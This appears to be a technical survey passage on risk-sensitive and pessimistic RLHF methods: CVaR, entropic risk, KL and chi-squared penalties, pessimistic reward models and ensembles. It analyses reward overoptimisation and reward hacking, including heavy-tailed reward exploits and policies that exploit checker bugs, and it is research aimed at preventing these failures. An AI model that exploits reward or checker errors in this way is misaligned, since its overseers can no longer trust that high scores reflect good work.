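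Unlike the entropic risk measure, CVaR ignores everything outside the chosen share α of worst outcomes. If the best outcome rose from 5 to 50, the mean would rise to 5.5, but CVaR at 20% would stay at −3.5. A designer can also rescale the rewards without changing α, because it has no unit.

CVaR is also the worst average that an adversary could produce by multiplying the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α. At α = 20%, the adversary can raise the chances of −6 and −1 from 10% to 50% each, which again gives −3.5. A policy with a good CVaR at 20% is therefore protected if bad outcomes are up to five times as common as in training, but not if the rewards themselves are wrong.

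### Training on the worst prompts

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) applied CVaR to RLHF in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. They trained models to continue film reviews in a positive tone, or to continue Wikipedia discussion comments and other web text without being toxic. Many prompts began with complaints or abuse. Public classifiers of sentiment and toxicity supplied the rewards and also scored the finished models.

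In each round, the model completes a batch of 128 prompts, and training uses only the completions with the lowest returns, except in the first 30 rounds, which use the whole batch so that the model also learns from successes. The share used then falls steadily and reaches α only in the last 5% of training. For film reviews, α was 40%, so the final rounds used 52 of the 128 completions. For the Wikipedia comments, it was 20%, or 26 completions. This method is inefficient, as *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* points out, because at α = 20% it discards four-fifths of the generated text.

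Training used a KL penalty throughout. Its coefficient β started at 0.2, and a controller adjusted it to move the divergence towards a target of 6. The table compares the results with those of ordinary RLHF, and higher scores are better. "Worst" refers to the test prompts that scored lowest before the model continued them.

| Task and model | Test prompts | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
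| Film reviews, GPT-2 | Worst | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Wikipedia comments, GPT-2 | Worst | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Other web text, GPT-2 | Worst | 2.56 | 2.83 |
| Other web text, GPT-2 | All | 4.29 | 4.58 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J | Worst | −1.51 | −1.11 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J | All | 1.01 | 1.24 |

The first three rows are averages over three training seeds, and the others use one seed. The two toxicity gains on the worst prompts are several times as large as the variation between seeds. The gain on film reviews with GPT-2 is less certain, because the standard deviations across seeds were 0.37 and 0.51. GPT-2 has 117 million parameters and GPT-J has 6 billion, so both are small by current standards.

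Risk aversion also raised the average over all prompts. This is odd, because ordinary RLHF maximises that average and should have scored higher if training had run to completion. Stricter risk levels did better. On film reviews, the average score rose from 1.57 at α = 40% to 1.74 at 30% and 1.76 at 20%. The model probably already handled the easy prompts well, so training on the hard ones improved it faster.

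The stricter risk levels also made the model worse at predicting real positive reviews, raising its perplexity on them from 46.3 to 48.6, as one would expect if the policy had moved further from the reference policy. A weaker KL penalty might have had some of the same effects, but Chaudhary and colleagues varied only the risk schedule, so one can't tell from their results how the effects of changing α differ from those of changing β.

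The risk parameter α and the KL penalty coefficient β also interact in the algorithm. The controller that adjusts β measures divergence only on the completions that training keeps. If these have diverged more or less than the rest of the batch, changing α also changes β.

### A KL penalty inside the risk measure

Chaudhary and colleagues apply CVaR to the reward after subtracting the KL term, so a completion can count as bad because of a low score or unnatural language. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use the same penalised reward but calculate CVaR separately for each prompt, over the responses the policy might give. They train a single model that takes α as an input, so a user can ask for more caution without retraining the model or changing β.

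This order of operations has a strange consequence. For a response y, the penalised reward is

r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

At the ordinary optimum π*, the penalised reward equals the certainty equivalent V for every response. CVaR, like Ito and Kashima's risk parameter, therefore has no spread to act on, and it equals V at every α. No other policy does better, because CVaR is never above the average and the average penalised reward is never above V. The ordinary RLHF optimum is therefore also the best policy at every risk level. The same is true when CVaR covers the worst prompts, because π* achieves the highest possible value on each prompt.

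The risk level does affect the optimum if CVaR applies to the plain reward and the KL penalty is subtracted afterwards. Suppose three responses have known rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the reference policy produces each with probability 1/3, β = 4 and α = 40%.

| Objective | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward, minus the KL penalty | 25% | 33% | 42% |
| CVaR of the penalised reward | 25% | 33% | 42% |
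| CVaR of the plain reward, minus the KL penalty | 21% | 39% | 39% |

The policy in the last row gives the worst response less often and treats the other two as equally good. No value of β could produce this policy from the average reward, since a response worth 2 would always become more likely relative to one worth 1, so α and β have different effects here.

Real models only approximate the optimum, so α can still matter when the KL penalty is inside the risk measure. In tests on models of up to 8 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues found that their single model nearly matched models trained for one risk level each. It worked better when α changed the model's weights than when α was given as text in the prompt. But if the theoretical optimum is the same at every α, the differences between risk levels must come from limits on the model or its training, so a developer can't assume that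 a given α will have the same effect on a larger model or after longer training.

### A risk measure on drift

*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the risk measure to the policy's drift from the reference. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO, from Rafailov and colleagues), which trains on pairs of chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward model. DPO treats β log(π/π_ref) as a response's reward, up to a constant, and trains the policy to give chosen responses higher implied rewards than rejected ones.

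Their method, Ra-DPO, adds a measure of drift for each response:

D(x,y) = Σ_t Φ[ log( π_ref(z | x, y_<t) / π(z | x, y_<t) ) ].

The sum runs over positions in the response. At each position, Φ summarises the log ratio over possible next tokens z, drawn from the reference policy. If Φ were the plain average, D would be a sum of KL divergences, as in an earlier method called TDPO. Zhang and colleagues use CVaR or the entropic risk measure instead, with a risk parameter μ. The training loss is

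−log σ( u − w β [D(x, rejected) − D(x, chosen)] ),

where σ is the logistic function, u is the difference between the two implied rewards and w is a weight. One version fixes w at 1. The other varies it and treats the chosen response's drift as a constant when updating the policy.

The experiments used a β of 0.1 and several values of μ and w. On film reviews with GPT-2 Large, Ra-DPO roughly matched or exceeded TDPO's accuracy in ranking pairs of responses and diverged less from the reference policy. It also diverged less on dialogue with Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. In a run with three seeds, its accuracy was similar to TDPO's and its training was more stable.

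A designer can therefore reduce drift without changing β, but this does not separate the KL penalty from caution about rewards. In DPO, a response's implied reward is its log ratio times β, so a wide spread in implied rewards is also a wide spread in drift. β, w and μ all help determine how far the policy moves, but none of them lowers the value of a response to account for uncertainty about its true reward. Zhang and colleagues warn that the method may not be fully effective against toxicity, since it is designed to preserve the reference model's abilities.

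The entropic version brings back a form of the tied rule, because if a developer doubled β and left μ alone, risk aversion in units of reward would halve. The theory applies a risk measure to values, which equal β times the log ratio plus a constant, and the derivation then moves β outside the measure. This is valid for CVaR, because doubling every outcome doubles CVaR. For the entropic risk measure, it is valid only if the risk parameter changes too, since μ applied to the log ratio corresponds to μ/β applied to the values. With β = 0.1, the tested settings of μ, which were 5, 7 and 9, correspond to 50, 70 and 90 when applied to the values.

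### Risk-seeking training for reasoning

For some tasks a designer wants the opposite attitude to risk. If a program can check answers, a model that solves a hard problem once in a hundred attempts is much more useful than one that never solves it. Researchers measure this ability with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. Standard reinforcement learning often raises pass@1 but makes answers less varied, and pass@k for large k can then fall below that of the model before reinforcement learning.

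Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, replace the average reward for each prompt with

(1/λ) log E_π[ exp(λr) ].

This is the certainty-equivalent formula from free-energy theory, with a positive λ for risk-seeking, but the average runs over the policy being trained instead of the reference policy. (Jiang and colleagues write λ as β.)

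Training changes the probability of each sampled response in proportion to a weight called the advantage. Here the advantage is

A(y) = (1/λ) ( exp(λr(y)) / mean of exp(λr) − 1 ),

where the mean is over 16 responses to the same prompt. The table shows how λ affects the weights when correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0.

| λ | Weight of the one correct answer in 16 | Weight of the one wrong answer in 16 | Total weight on the hard prompt, relative to the easy one |
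|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | −0.94 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.14 | −0.43 | 5 |
| 8 | 1.87 | −0.12 | 15 |

With λ = 0, a prompt that the model solves once in 16 attempts counts as much as one it fails once in 16, but with λ = 2 it counts five times as much. The weight on the rare success is slightly lower at λ = 8 than at λ = 2, which fits Jiang and colleagues' proof that increasing λ beyond some point slows the policy's progress towards the best answer.

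They show why this helps using an example with 100 actions whose rewards are fixed. The policy started concentrated on an action with a reward of 0.6, while the best action had a reward of 1. It found the best action when λ was 4 or more, but stayed at 0.6 when λ was below 4.

The language model experiments used λ = 0, 2, 4 and 8, with a KL coefficient of 0. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for three of the models, as pass@1 followed by pass@32.

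| Model | Before training | Risk-neutral (λ = 0) | Risk-seeking (λ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.7% / 30.5% | 21.4% / 37.5% | 21.3% / 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.9% / 28.7% | 26.6% / 45.3% | 28.6% / 48.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.8% / 38.4% | 27.7% / 48.1% | 30.3% / 53.1% |

Risk-seeking training improved pass@32 by 3 to 5 points in these runs and left pass@1 about the same or slightly higher. The larger values of λ also raised pass@32, but λ = 2 gave the best balance between pass@32 and pass@1. Five of the six benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems, so differences of a point or two may not carry over to other problems.

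On five of the benchmarks, 8% of problems went from never solved under neutral training to sometimes solved, while 3% went the other way. But easy problems were solved less reliably, as 3% of all problems went from always solved to usually solved and 1% went the other way. A user who gets only one answer may mind these new errors more than a user who can check many.

Since β was 0 in every run, the tied rule would have required unlimited pessimism, yet risk-seeking worked well in the experiment. A developer might also want risk-seeking with a KL penalty, for instance to keep a coding assistant's explanations readable while it explores unusual solutions. The mathematics allows this combination. If two responses are worth 0 and 1, the reference policy gives each half the time, and β = 1, then the optimal policy gives the better response 65% of the time at λ = 2, 73% at λ = 0 and 81% at λ =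 −2.

With β = 0, the optimal policy always gives the better response, whatever the value of λ. The benefits that Jiang and colleagues found must therefore come from the course of training, and their experiments don't show the effect of λ when a KL penalty also changes the optimal policy.

### Opposite signs, same prompts

In *RiskPO*, Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a risk-averse objective for mathematics, coding and problems with images, and beat standard training on both pass@1 and pass@k. They grouped several questions into a bundle and scored the bundle by its number of correct answers. Training gave extra weight to the lowest-scoring bundles and left out the highest-scoring ones. A question that the model always gets wrong can still affect training, because the other questions in its bundle create differences in score.

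Risk-seeking and risk-averse training can both help because they act on different spreads of outcomes. Jiang and colleagues' risk-seeking method compares answers to the same prompt, and a correct answer to a hard prompt is an unusually good outcome. Ren and colleagues' risk-averse method compares bundles of different questions, where hard questions produce unusually bad outcomes. Both methods therefore shift training towards hard questions. Chaudhary and colleagues' risk-averse method does something similar because it ranks completions of different prompts against one another within a batch.

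The terms "risk-averse" and "risk-seeking" are ambiguous until a developer specifies what varies. *CurveRL* (2026) notes that researchers on risk-sensitive training have never agreed on one best risk measure, and it treats the choice as a matter of the designer's attitude. It also proves that a larger risk-seeking parameter puts more weight on prompts with low success rates.

### Exact scores and doubtful scores

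These studies show that a risk parameter can change training while the KL coefficient stays fixed or is absent. They provide less evidence that the two have distinct effects at the optimum, because none of the experiments described here varied both. The controller in Chaudhary and colleagues' method could change β, but only in response to the measured divergence.

None of these parameters measures reward uncertainty either. Chaudhary and colleagues write that risk in reinforcement learning can include "sensitivity to modeling errors", but their algorithm treats every classifier score as correct. If the toxicity classifier misses a sarcastic insult and gives it a high score, the completion falls outside the worst 20% and training discards it. Overestimates like this one are the errors most likely to cause overoptimisation, and a method that trains only on low-scoring completions will tend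 to miss them. The experiments could not have revealed this problem because the same classifiers were used to evaluate the finished models.

Risk-seeking training can make such errors worse. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one of 16 answers to a hard problem. At λ = 2, the false success gets a weight of 2.14, more than twice its weight under neutral training. The formula would give a lucky correct answer the same weight.

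A designer can address this by applying the pessimism coefficient θ to each answer before λ combines the answers. An accepted answer of this kind that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1 has an effective reward of 0.38 at θ = 1, and its weight at λ = 2 falls from 2.14 to 0.50. The policy can then favor rare successes while giving less weight to doubtful ones. This requires opposite signs for the two kinds of risk, and neither sign depends on the strength of the KL penalty.

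## Using one control without the other

If the KL penalty and pessimism have different effects, removing one should cause a different failure from removing the other. Theoretical results show that a policy trained with only a KL penalty can score extremely well while gaining almost nothing of value. A policy trained on a pessimistic reward without a KL penalty moved about twelve times as far from the reference policy as an ordinary KL-penalised one, but judges rated the two about equally good.

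### A KL penalty with heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the learned reward as the true reward plus an error, and examines how common very large errors are among the reference policy's responses. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, the chance of a value above t falls at least exponentially fast as t grows. In a heavy-tailed distribution, it falls more slowly than any exponential, so extreme values are rare but still matter.

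If the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies combine an arbitrarily high average learned reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. One such policy raises the total probability of responses scoring above a high threshold t to c/t, where c can be any positive constant. Each of these responses scores more than t, so together they raise the average by at least about c. The divergence is at most about (c/t) log(1/q), where q is the reference policy's probability of scoring above t. With a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

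Suppose the learned reward follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, as in Kwa and colleagues' illustration. Suppose also that the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and that c is 10. The last column gives √(2 × KL), the largest gain in true reward that any policy could achieve at that divergence.

| Threshold t | Probability of scoring above t | KL divergence | Average learned reward | Largest possible true gain |
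|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.05 | 15 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 15 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 15 | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 15 | 0.07 |

If the reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, raising β does not give the penalised objective a maximum. The average of exp(r/β) under that policy is infinite at every β, so the certainty equivalent V is infinite too.

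The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may not find them. In the last row, the policy relies on responses that the reference policy gives about once in 900 trillion attempts, so an algorithm that learns from sampled responses may never encounter one. Kwa and colleagues also point out that other high-scoring policies that move far from the reference policy may be truly better. They worry more about training with a cap on the divergence, or with a controller that holds it near a target. The cap limits the true reward but not the learned one. Once the learned reward is large, a policy can gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by keeping its ordinary answers good.

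Explicit pessimism limits how much a high score can raise a response's effective reward. If the true reward has probability p of being b or less, then E[exp(−θr)] is at least p exp(−θb), so the effective reward is at most b + (1/θ) log(1/p). Suppose a response scores 100,000 but has a 10% chance of a true reward of 0. At θ = 1, its effective reward is at most 2.3 however high its score, as long as the uncertainty estimate includes that 10% chance.

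### Light tails and dependent errors

When the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, a KL penalty is enough. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each response by exp(true reward/β) × exp(error/β). Because the error is independent of the true reward, the second factor has the same average at every level of true reward and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. The policy therefore has the same distribution of true rewards as one trained on the true reward at the same β. Its KL penalty is larger, though, because it also selects for errors that don't improve the response. If the true reward is normal with a variance of 1, its average rises by 1/β, and Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that it grows without limit as β approaches zero.

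In this case, however, a weaker penalty always gives a higher true reward. The result therefore explains why a KL-penalised policy can do well despite a noisy reward, but not why the learned reward and the true reward diverge in experiments.

To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed for the smaller model on random tokens and for Starling on the Llama texts. The distribution of Starling's scores on random tokens was ambiguous.

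Sampling reveals little about the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored only about 2.6 above the chat model's average, and the chat model would almost never write it. A policy that produced that sequence 1% of the time would raise its average reward by about 0.026 at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it cannot rule out worse cases. Light-tailed scores also suggest but do not prove that the errors are light-tailed.

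If the tails are light, overoptimisation must come from errors that depend on the true reward. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for mediocre responses, whose true reward lies between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. A response that scores above 10 is then almost certainly a mediocre one with a large error, and selecting for still higher scores never brings the average true reward above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but a direct calculation gives 1. In either case it stays finite.)

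A measure of uncertainty for each response could identify these mediocre responses, but the deduction based on it would have to be large enough. Deducting a fixed 2θ from a score of 10 has little effect when θ is small.

### A penalty that grows faster with distance

Another remedy is to keep measuring distance from the reference policy but to penalise large moves more heavily. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimisation and add a second penalty based on the χ² divergence. Let z be the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), which shows how many times likelier a response has become. Their total penalty is

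β E_ref[ ½(z − 1)² + z log z ].

The first term is the χ² divergence and the second is the KL divergence. The derivative of the bracket is z + log z, so slightly raising a response's probability changes the penalty at a rate of β(z + log z). At the optimum, each response's learned reward minus β(z + log z) equals the same constant. With the KL penalty alone, log z replaces z + log z.

The table shows how much more learned reward a response needs than one whose probability has not changed.

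| Times likelier than under the reference policy | KL penalty alone | KL and χ² penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69β | 1.69β |
| 10 | 2.3β | 11.3β |
| 100 | 4.6β | 103.6β |
| 1,000 | 6.9β | 1,006β |

Suppose the reference policy gives a response once in 1,000 attempts, the reward model scores it 1 and all others 0, and β = 0.05. With the KL penalty alone, the optimal policy gives this response more than 99.999% of the time. With both penalties, it gives the response 1.8% of the time, so it loses very little if the score is a mistake but misses most of the benefit if the score is right. A designer who trusts the score and keeps both penalties would need to lower β to about 0.002 for the policy to give the response half the time.

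The χ² divergence also has a closer connection to reward error. As Tang and colleagues showed, the average error under a policy is at most ε√C, where ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training data and C is 1 plus twice the χ² divergence as Huang and colleagues define it. Since ε√C is never more than βC/2 + ε²/(2β), this gives

average true reward ≥ average learned reward − β × (χ² divergence) − β/2 − ε²/(2β).

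The last two terms do not depend on the policy, so maximising the learned reward minus the χ² penalty maximises a guaranteed minimum for the true reward. A similar guarantee for the KL penalty requires the average of an exponential of the error to be finite, which fails when the error has heavy tails. The χ² version only needs the error to have finite variance. In the heavy-tailed sketch, the KL divergence falls from 1.05 to 0.0024 as t rises from 100 to 100,000, while the χ² divergence rises from about 4,500 to 4.5 million.

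Huang and colleagues use this property to prove that their method, χPO, needs data covering only the policy one hopes to match, not every policy it might choose. In one constructed problem, ordinary DPO's error shrinks only as 1/log n with n comparisons, even at the best β, while χPO's shrinks as 1/√n. Halving the error therefore takes about 4n comparisons with χPO and n² with DPO.

χPO still multiplies its KL and χ² terms by a single coefficient. It includes the KL term for a technical reason, to keep every probability above zero so that the method can train directly on preference pairs as DPO does. χPO therefore changes the form of caution without providing separate controls for how far the policy may move and how much to discount a doubtful score. Giving the two terms separate weights wouldn't provide those controls either. Both terms depend only on z, the ratio of the policy's probability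 for a response to the reference model's, and at the optimum z always increases with the learned reward. The combined penalty, like the KL penalty alone, therefore cannot reverse a preference for a higher-scoring response whose score is doubtful.

In a summarisation experiment with three seeds, χPO and DPO did about equally well at their best settings, with win rates of 56.5% and 55.8% after one pass through the data at β = 0.05. After four passes, the rates fell to 48.0% and 38.0%. At β = 0.005, χPO stayed between 50.6% and 52.8%, while DPO fell from 14.7% after one pass to 0.5% after four. These results are good evidence that χPO is less sensitive to a badly chosen β, but weaker evidence that it produces a better policy, especially since the same β lets a DPO policy move much further from the reference policy.

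### A pessimistic reward model without a KL penalty

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, put the caution into the reward model itself. Their method, PET, starts with an ordinary reward model and fine-tunes it to minimise

prediction loss on human comparisons + w × (average reward of an optimised policy − average reward of a reference policy).

The second term lowers the scores of responses that an optimiser would choose, while the first stops the model from lowering scores that the comparisons support. Scores therefore fall mainly where the human data are inconclusive.

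Training a new policy after every change to the reward model would be slow and unstable, so PET uses best-of-n sampling instead. For each prompt, it samples 64 responses from a base policy and picks the one with the highest reward. A training step then lowers the reward model's score for that response relative to a reference response. PET does not need to train a separate policy, because picking the response with the highest reward already maximises expected reward among all best-of-n policies.

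The weight w acts as the pessimism coefficient θ. It has the same unit, one over reward, and sets how much accuracy on the comparisons the adversary may give up to lower the policy's reward. Xu and colleagues, who write w as 1/β (their β is unrelated to the KL penalty), set it to 0.1. Under the tied rule, a policy trained without a KL penalty would need unlimited pessimism.

The models that summarised Reddit posts had 1 billion parameters, and a 32-billion-parameter language model judged their summaries against ones written by people. The table shows the results of training with PPO on each reward model, with and without a KL penalty.

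| Reward model | With a KL penalty: win rate | With a KL penalty: divergence | Without: win rate | Without: divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

With neither control, the policy collapsed, but either one alone prevented this. The policy trained with only the KL penalty and the one trained with only PET did about equally well against the human summaries, although their divergences from the reference policy were 9.2 and 114, respectively. A policy can therefore be good even when it is far from the reference policy, and a tight KL penalty would rule out such a policy. In direct comparisons with six alternatives, the policy trained with PET and no KL penalty won between 50.1% and 72.0% of the time.

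The policy with both controls did worse than either single-control policy. Xu and colleagues conclude that adding a KL penalty to a pessimistic reward is too cautious. The divergences complicate this explanation, because the policy with both controls moved slightly further from the reference model than the one trained on the ordinary reward with a KL penalty. The table gives only one result per setting, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

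Their best-of-n results allow a fairer comparison because the two selection methods stay at similar distances from the base policy. With 16 to 128 samples, picking by the pessimistic reward gave win rates 2.6 to 9.8 percentage points higher than picking by the ordinary reward.

PET's theoretical guarantee covers only best-of-n policies. If the reward model can represent the true reward, the selected policy will do nearly as well as any other best-of-n policy that the data cover, with a gap that shrinks as 1/√N for N comparisons. A best-of-64 policy has a KL divergence of about 3.2 nats from its base policy, while the PPO policy reached 114 nats. The good result at that distance is encouraging, but the theory does not explain it.

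On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, PET with PPO scored 98.3%, compared with 91.8% for PPO with a KL penalty and 95.0% for DPO. The model that supplied the preference labels also scored the reviews, so the score is the true reward for this task. But it measures only sentiment and would not reveal a loss of variety or coherence in the reviews. A later version of the work, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF*, reports that PET largely removed the reward model's bias toward long responses, which all the members of an ensemble can share.

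### Distance in the reward model's own features

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replace the KL penalty with a penalty on a different measure of distance from the initial model. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a short list of numbers, called features, and learns to discard information that does not help predict human preferences. During reinforcement learning, they subtract from the reward γ times the distance between a response's features and the average features of the initial model's responses.

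The measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which is expressed in standard deviations and accounts for correlations between features. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another has 0.1, a shift of 0.5 is a distance of 0.5 in the first but 5 in the second. A response with unusual wording but ordinary features receives almost no deduction, whereas a KL penalty discourages any wording that the reference policy rarely uses.

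Miao and colleagues prove that this penalty is equivalent to pessimism under certain assumptions. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the features, uᵀh, and the comparisons leave a set of plausible weights u around the estimate û. If the set contains every u with (u − û)ᵀS(u − û) ≤ B, where S summarises the features in the comparison data, then the lowest plausible reward for a response is

ûᵀh − √B √(hᵀS⁻¹h).

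Zhang and colleagues' AdvPO uses a deduction of the same form. Miao and colleagues then assume that the compared responses resemble those of the initial model, so S can be computed from those instead. They also measure h from the average feature list rather than from zero, which makes the deduction a constant times the Mahalanobis distance.

"Equivalent" is too strong for the general case. InfoRM computes the reward with a small neural network rather than a weighted sum, and preference data often come from other models. The proof also moves the minimum over u inside the average over responses, which gives each response its own adversary. This is more pessimistic than AdvPO, which has a single adversary for all responses. Finally, S grows with the number of comparisons, so for a fixed B, four times as much data should halve the deduction. The trained method has a fixed γ, so a developer would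 have to lower it by hand.

The experiments used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives the range of results across the four models when GPT-4 judged policies with the feature penalty against two alternatives trained on the same reward model. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Opponent | Prompts testing helpfulness | Prompts testing harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| InfoRM with a KL penalty | Won 51–62%, lost 13–17% | Won 30–33%, lost 24–28% |
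| InfoRM with no penalty | Won 26–32%, lost 19–28% | Won 35–44%, lost 16–20% |

On helpfulness, most of the feature penalty's advantage over the KL penalty seems to come from removing the KL penalty, since the policy with no penalty did almost as well as the policy with the feature penalty. On harmlessness, where reward hacking was more common, the feature penalty clearly helped, and a KL penalty provided much of the same benefit. A different KL coefficient might have changed the helpfulness comparison considerably.

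Miao and colleagues found that γ = 0.1 worked best. They also suggest choosing γ by counting how many of the trained policy's responses are outliers in the feature space. This count rose late in training when γ was below 0.1, so it could help a designer set the level of caution without a gold reward. The count is less useful for judging whether the penalty improves answers, because the penalty directly discourages outliers.

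### Pessimism in direct preference optimisation

χPO's guarantee assumes that the responses people compared came from the reference policy. Public preference datasets often break this assumption. UltraFeedback, for example, contains responses from many models, including GPT-4. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, avoid the assumption by using an ensemble.

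PEPO splits the comparisons into L separate parts and trains one DPO policy on each, with a slight shift in the training loss that makes the estimates more conservative. For each response, it takes the lowest implied reward, β log(π/π_ref), among the L policies, then finds the policy that maximizes this reward under the usual KL penalty. The reference policy and β cancel, so the combined policy gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any of the L policies gives it, after an adjustment that puts their rewards on a common zero point.

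Suppose one member gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, while the other gives them 10%, 40% and 50%. The lowest probabilities for each response are 10%, 40% and 10%, which rescale to about 17%, 67% and 17%. Averaging the two members' probabilities would give 30%, 40% and 30%. PEPO thus favours the response on which both members agree.

One can sample from the combined policy by drawing a response from either member and accepting it with a certain probability. That probability is the lower of the two members' probabilities for the response, divided by the probability from the member that produced it. In the example, this accepts 60% of draws. More draws are rejected when the members disagree more, so for large experiments Barla and colleagues use a faster approximation that takes the minimum one token at a time.

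PEPO keeps both controls. The KL coefficient β sets how strongly each member of the ensemble responds to its comparisons, and at every β the method uses the worst case over the members. The number of members changes how severe that worst case is, but it is an imperfect control because each extra member also leaves less data for the others. With two or three members, depending on the model, win rates rose and then levelled off, while DPO's rose and then fell. Adding more members made two of the models worse.

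At each method's best point in training, PEPO beat the initial model 76.1% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and χPO beat it 70.7% of the time. With Mistral, the figures were 87.2% and 82.8%. These differences are several times the standard errors, which reflect variation among prompts but not among training runs. The proof that PEPO avoids overoptimisation applies only to a finite table of prompts and responses, and its bound grows with the square of the number of possible responses. That number is enormous for real text, so the experiments are a better reason to use PEPO than the proof is.

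### Checked answers and no KL penalty

Researchers most often use neither control when they train models on answers that a program can check. Wang and colleagues cite two examples from 2025. Hu and colleagues improved reasoning at large scale with PPO, rule-based rewards and no KL penalty. Yu and colleagues removed the penalty from a version of GRPO, arguing that a large divergence is acceptable when it supports better reasoning. Lambert's 2026 examples show that the practice has continued, but *Rate or Fate?* (2026) notes that many PPO-style and GRPO-style algorithms still add a KL penalty.

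*Rate or Fate?* analyses a simplified KL penalty that applies only to the total probability of wrong answers. The penalty pulls the log-odds of a wrong answer back towards their value under the reference policy, with a force proportional to β. If the reference policy is wrong 90% of the time and the checker is reliable, this pull only slows learning, so developers might drop the penalty.

Pass-or-fail rewards also avoid the problem with heavy-tailed rewards. When every reward lies between 0 and 1, a policy's average reward can differ from the reference policy's by at most √(KL/2), so a tiny divergence can't produce a huge reward. Without the KL penalty, nothing keeps this difference small, but the average reward still can't exceed 1.

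Setting β = 0 also makes every policy that gives only accepted answers equally good, so the details of training decide which one emerges. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that as a positive β approaches zero, the KL-penalised optimum instead approaches the reference policy restricted to accepted answers.

Suppose the reference policy gives wrong answers 90% of the time, a clear correct proof 8% of the time, and an obscure proof that the checker also accepts 2% of the time. With a very small β, the trained policy gives the clear proof 80% of the time and the obscure one 20%. With β = 0, it could give the obscure proof every time. If that proof exploits a bug in the checker, the KL penalty reduces the damage but does not eliminate it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that, in general, the penalty limits how much a policy changes but not the direction of the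 change, because the penalty does not depend on which accepted answers are correct.

Pessimism about uncertain rewards can make the policy favor the clear proof. If the obscure proof is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, its effective reward at θ = 1 is 0.38, while the clear proof keeps its reward of 1. At β = 0.1, the policy then gives the obscure proof about 0.05% of the time instead of 20%. With β = 0, it would give only the clear proof. A single pass-or-fail result gives both accepted proofs the same score, so the designer needs some other reason to doubt one more than the other, such as a second checker that rejects it.
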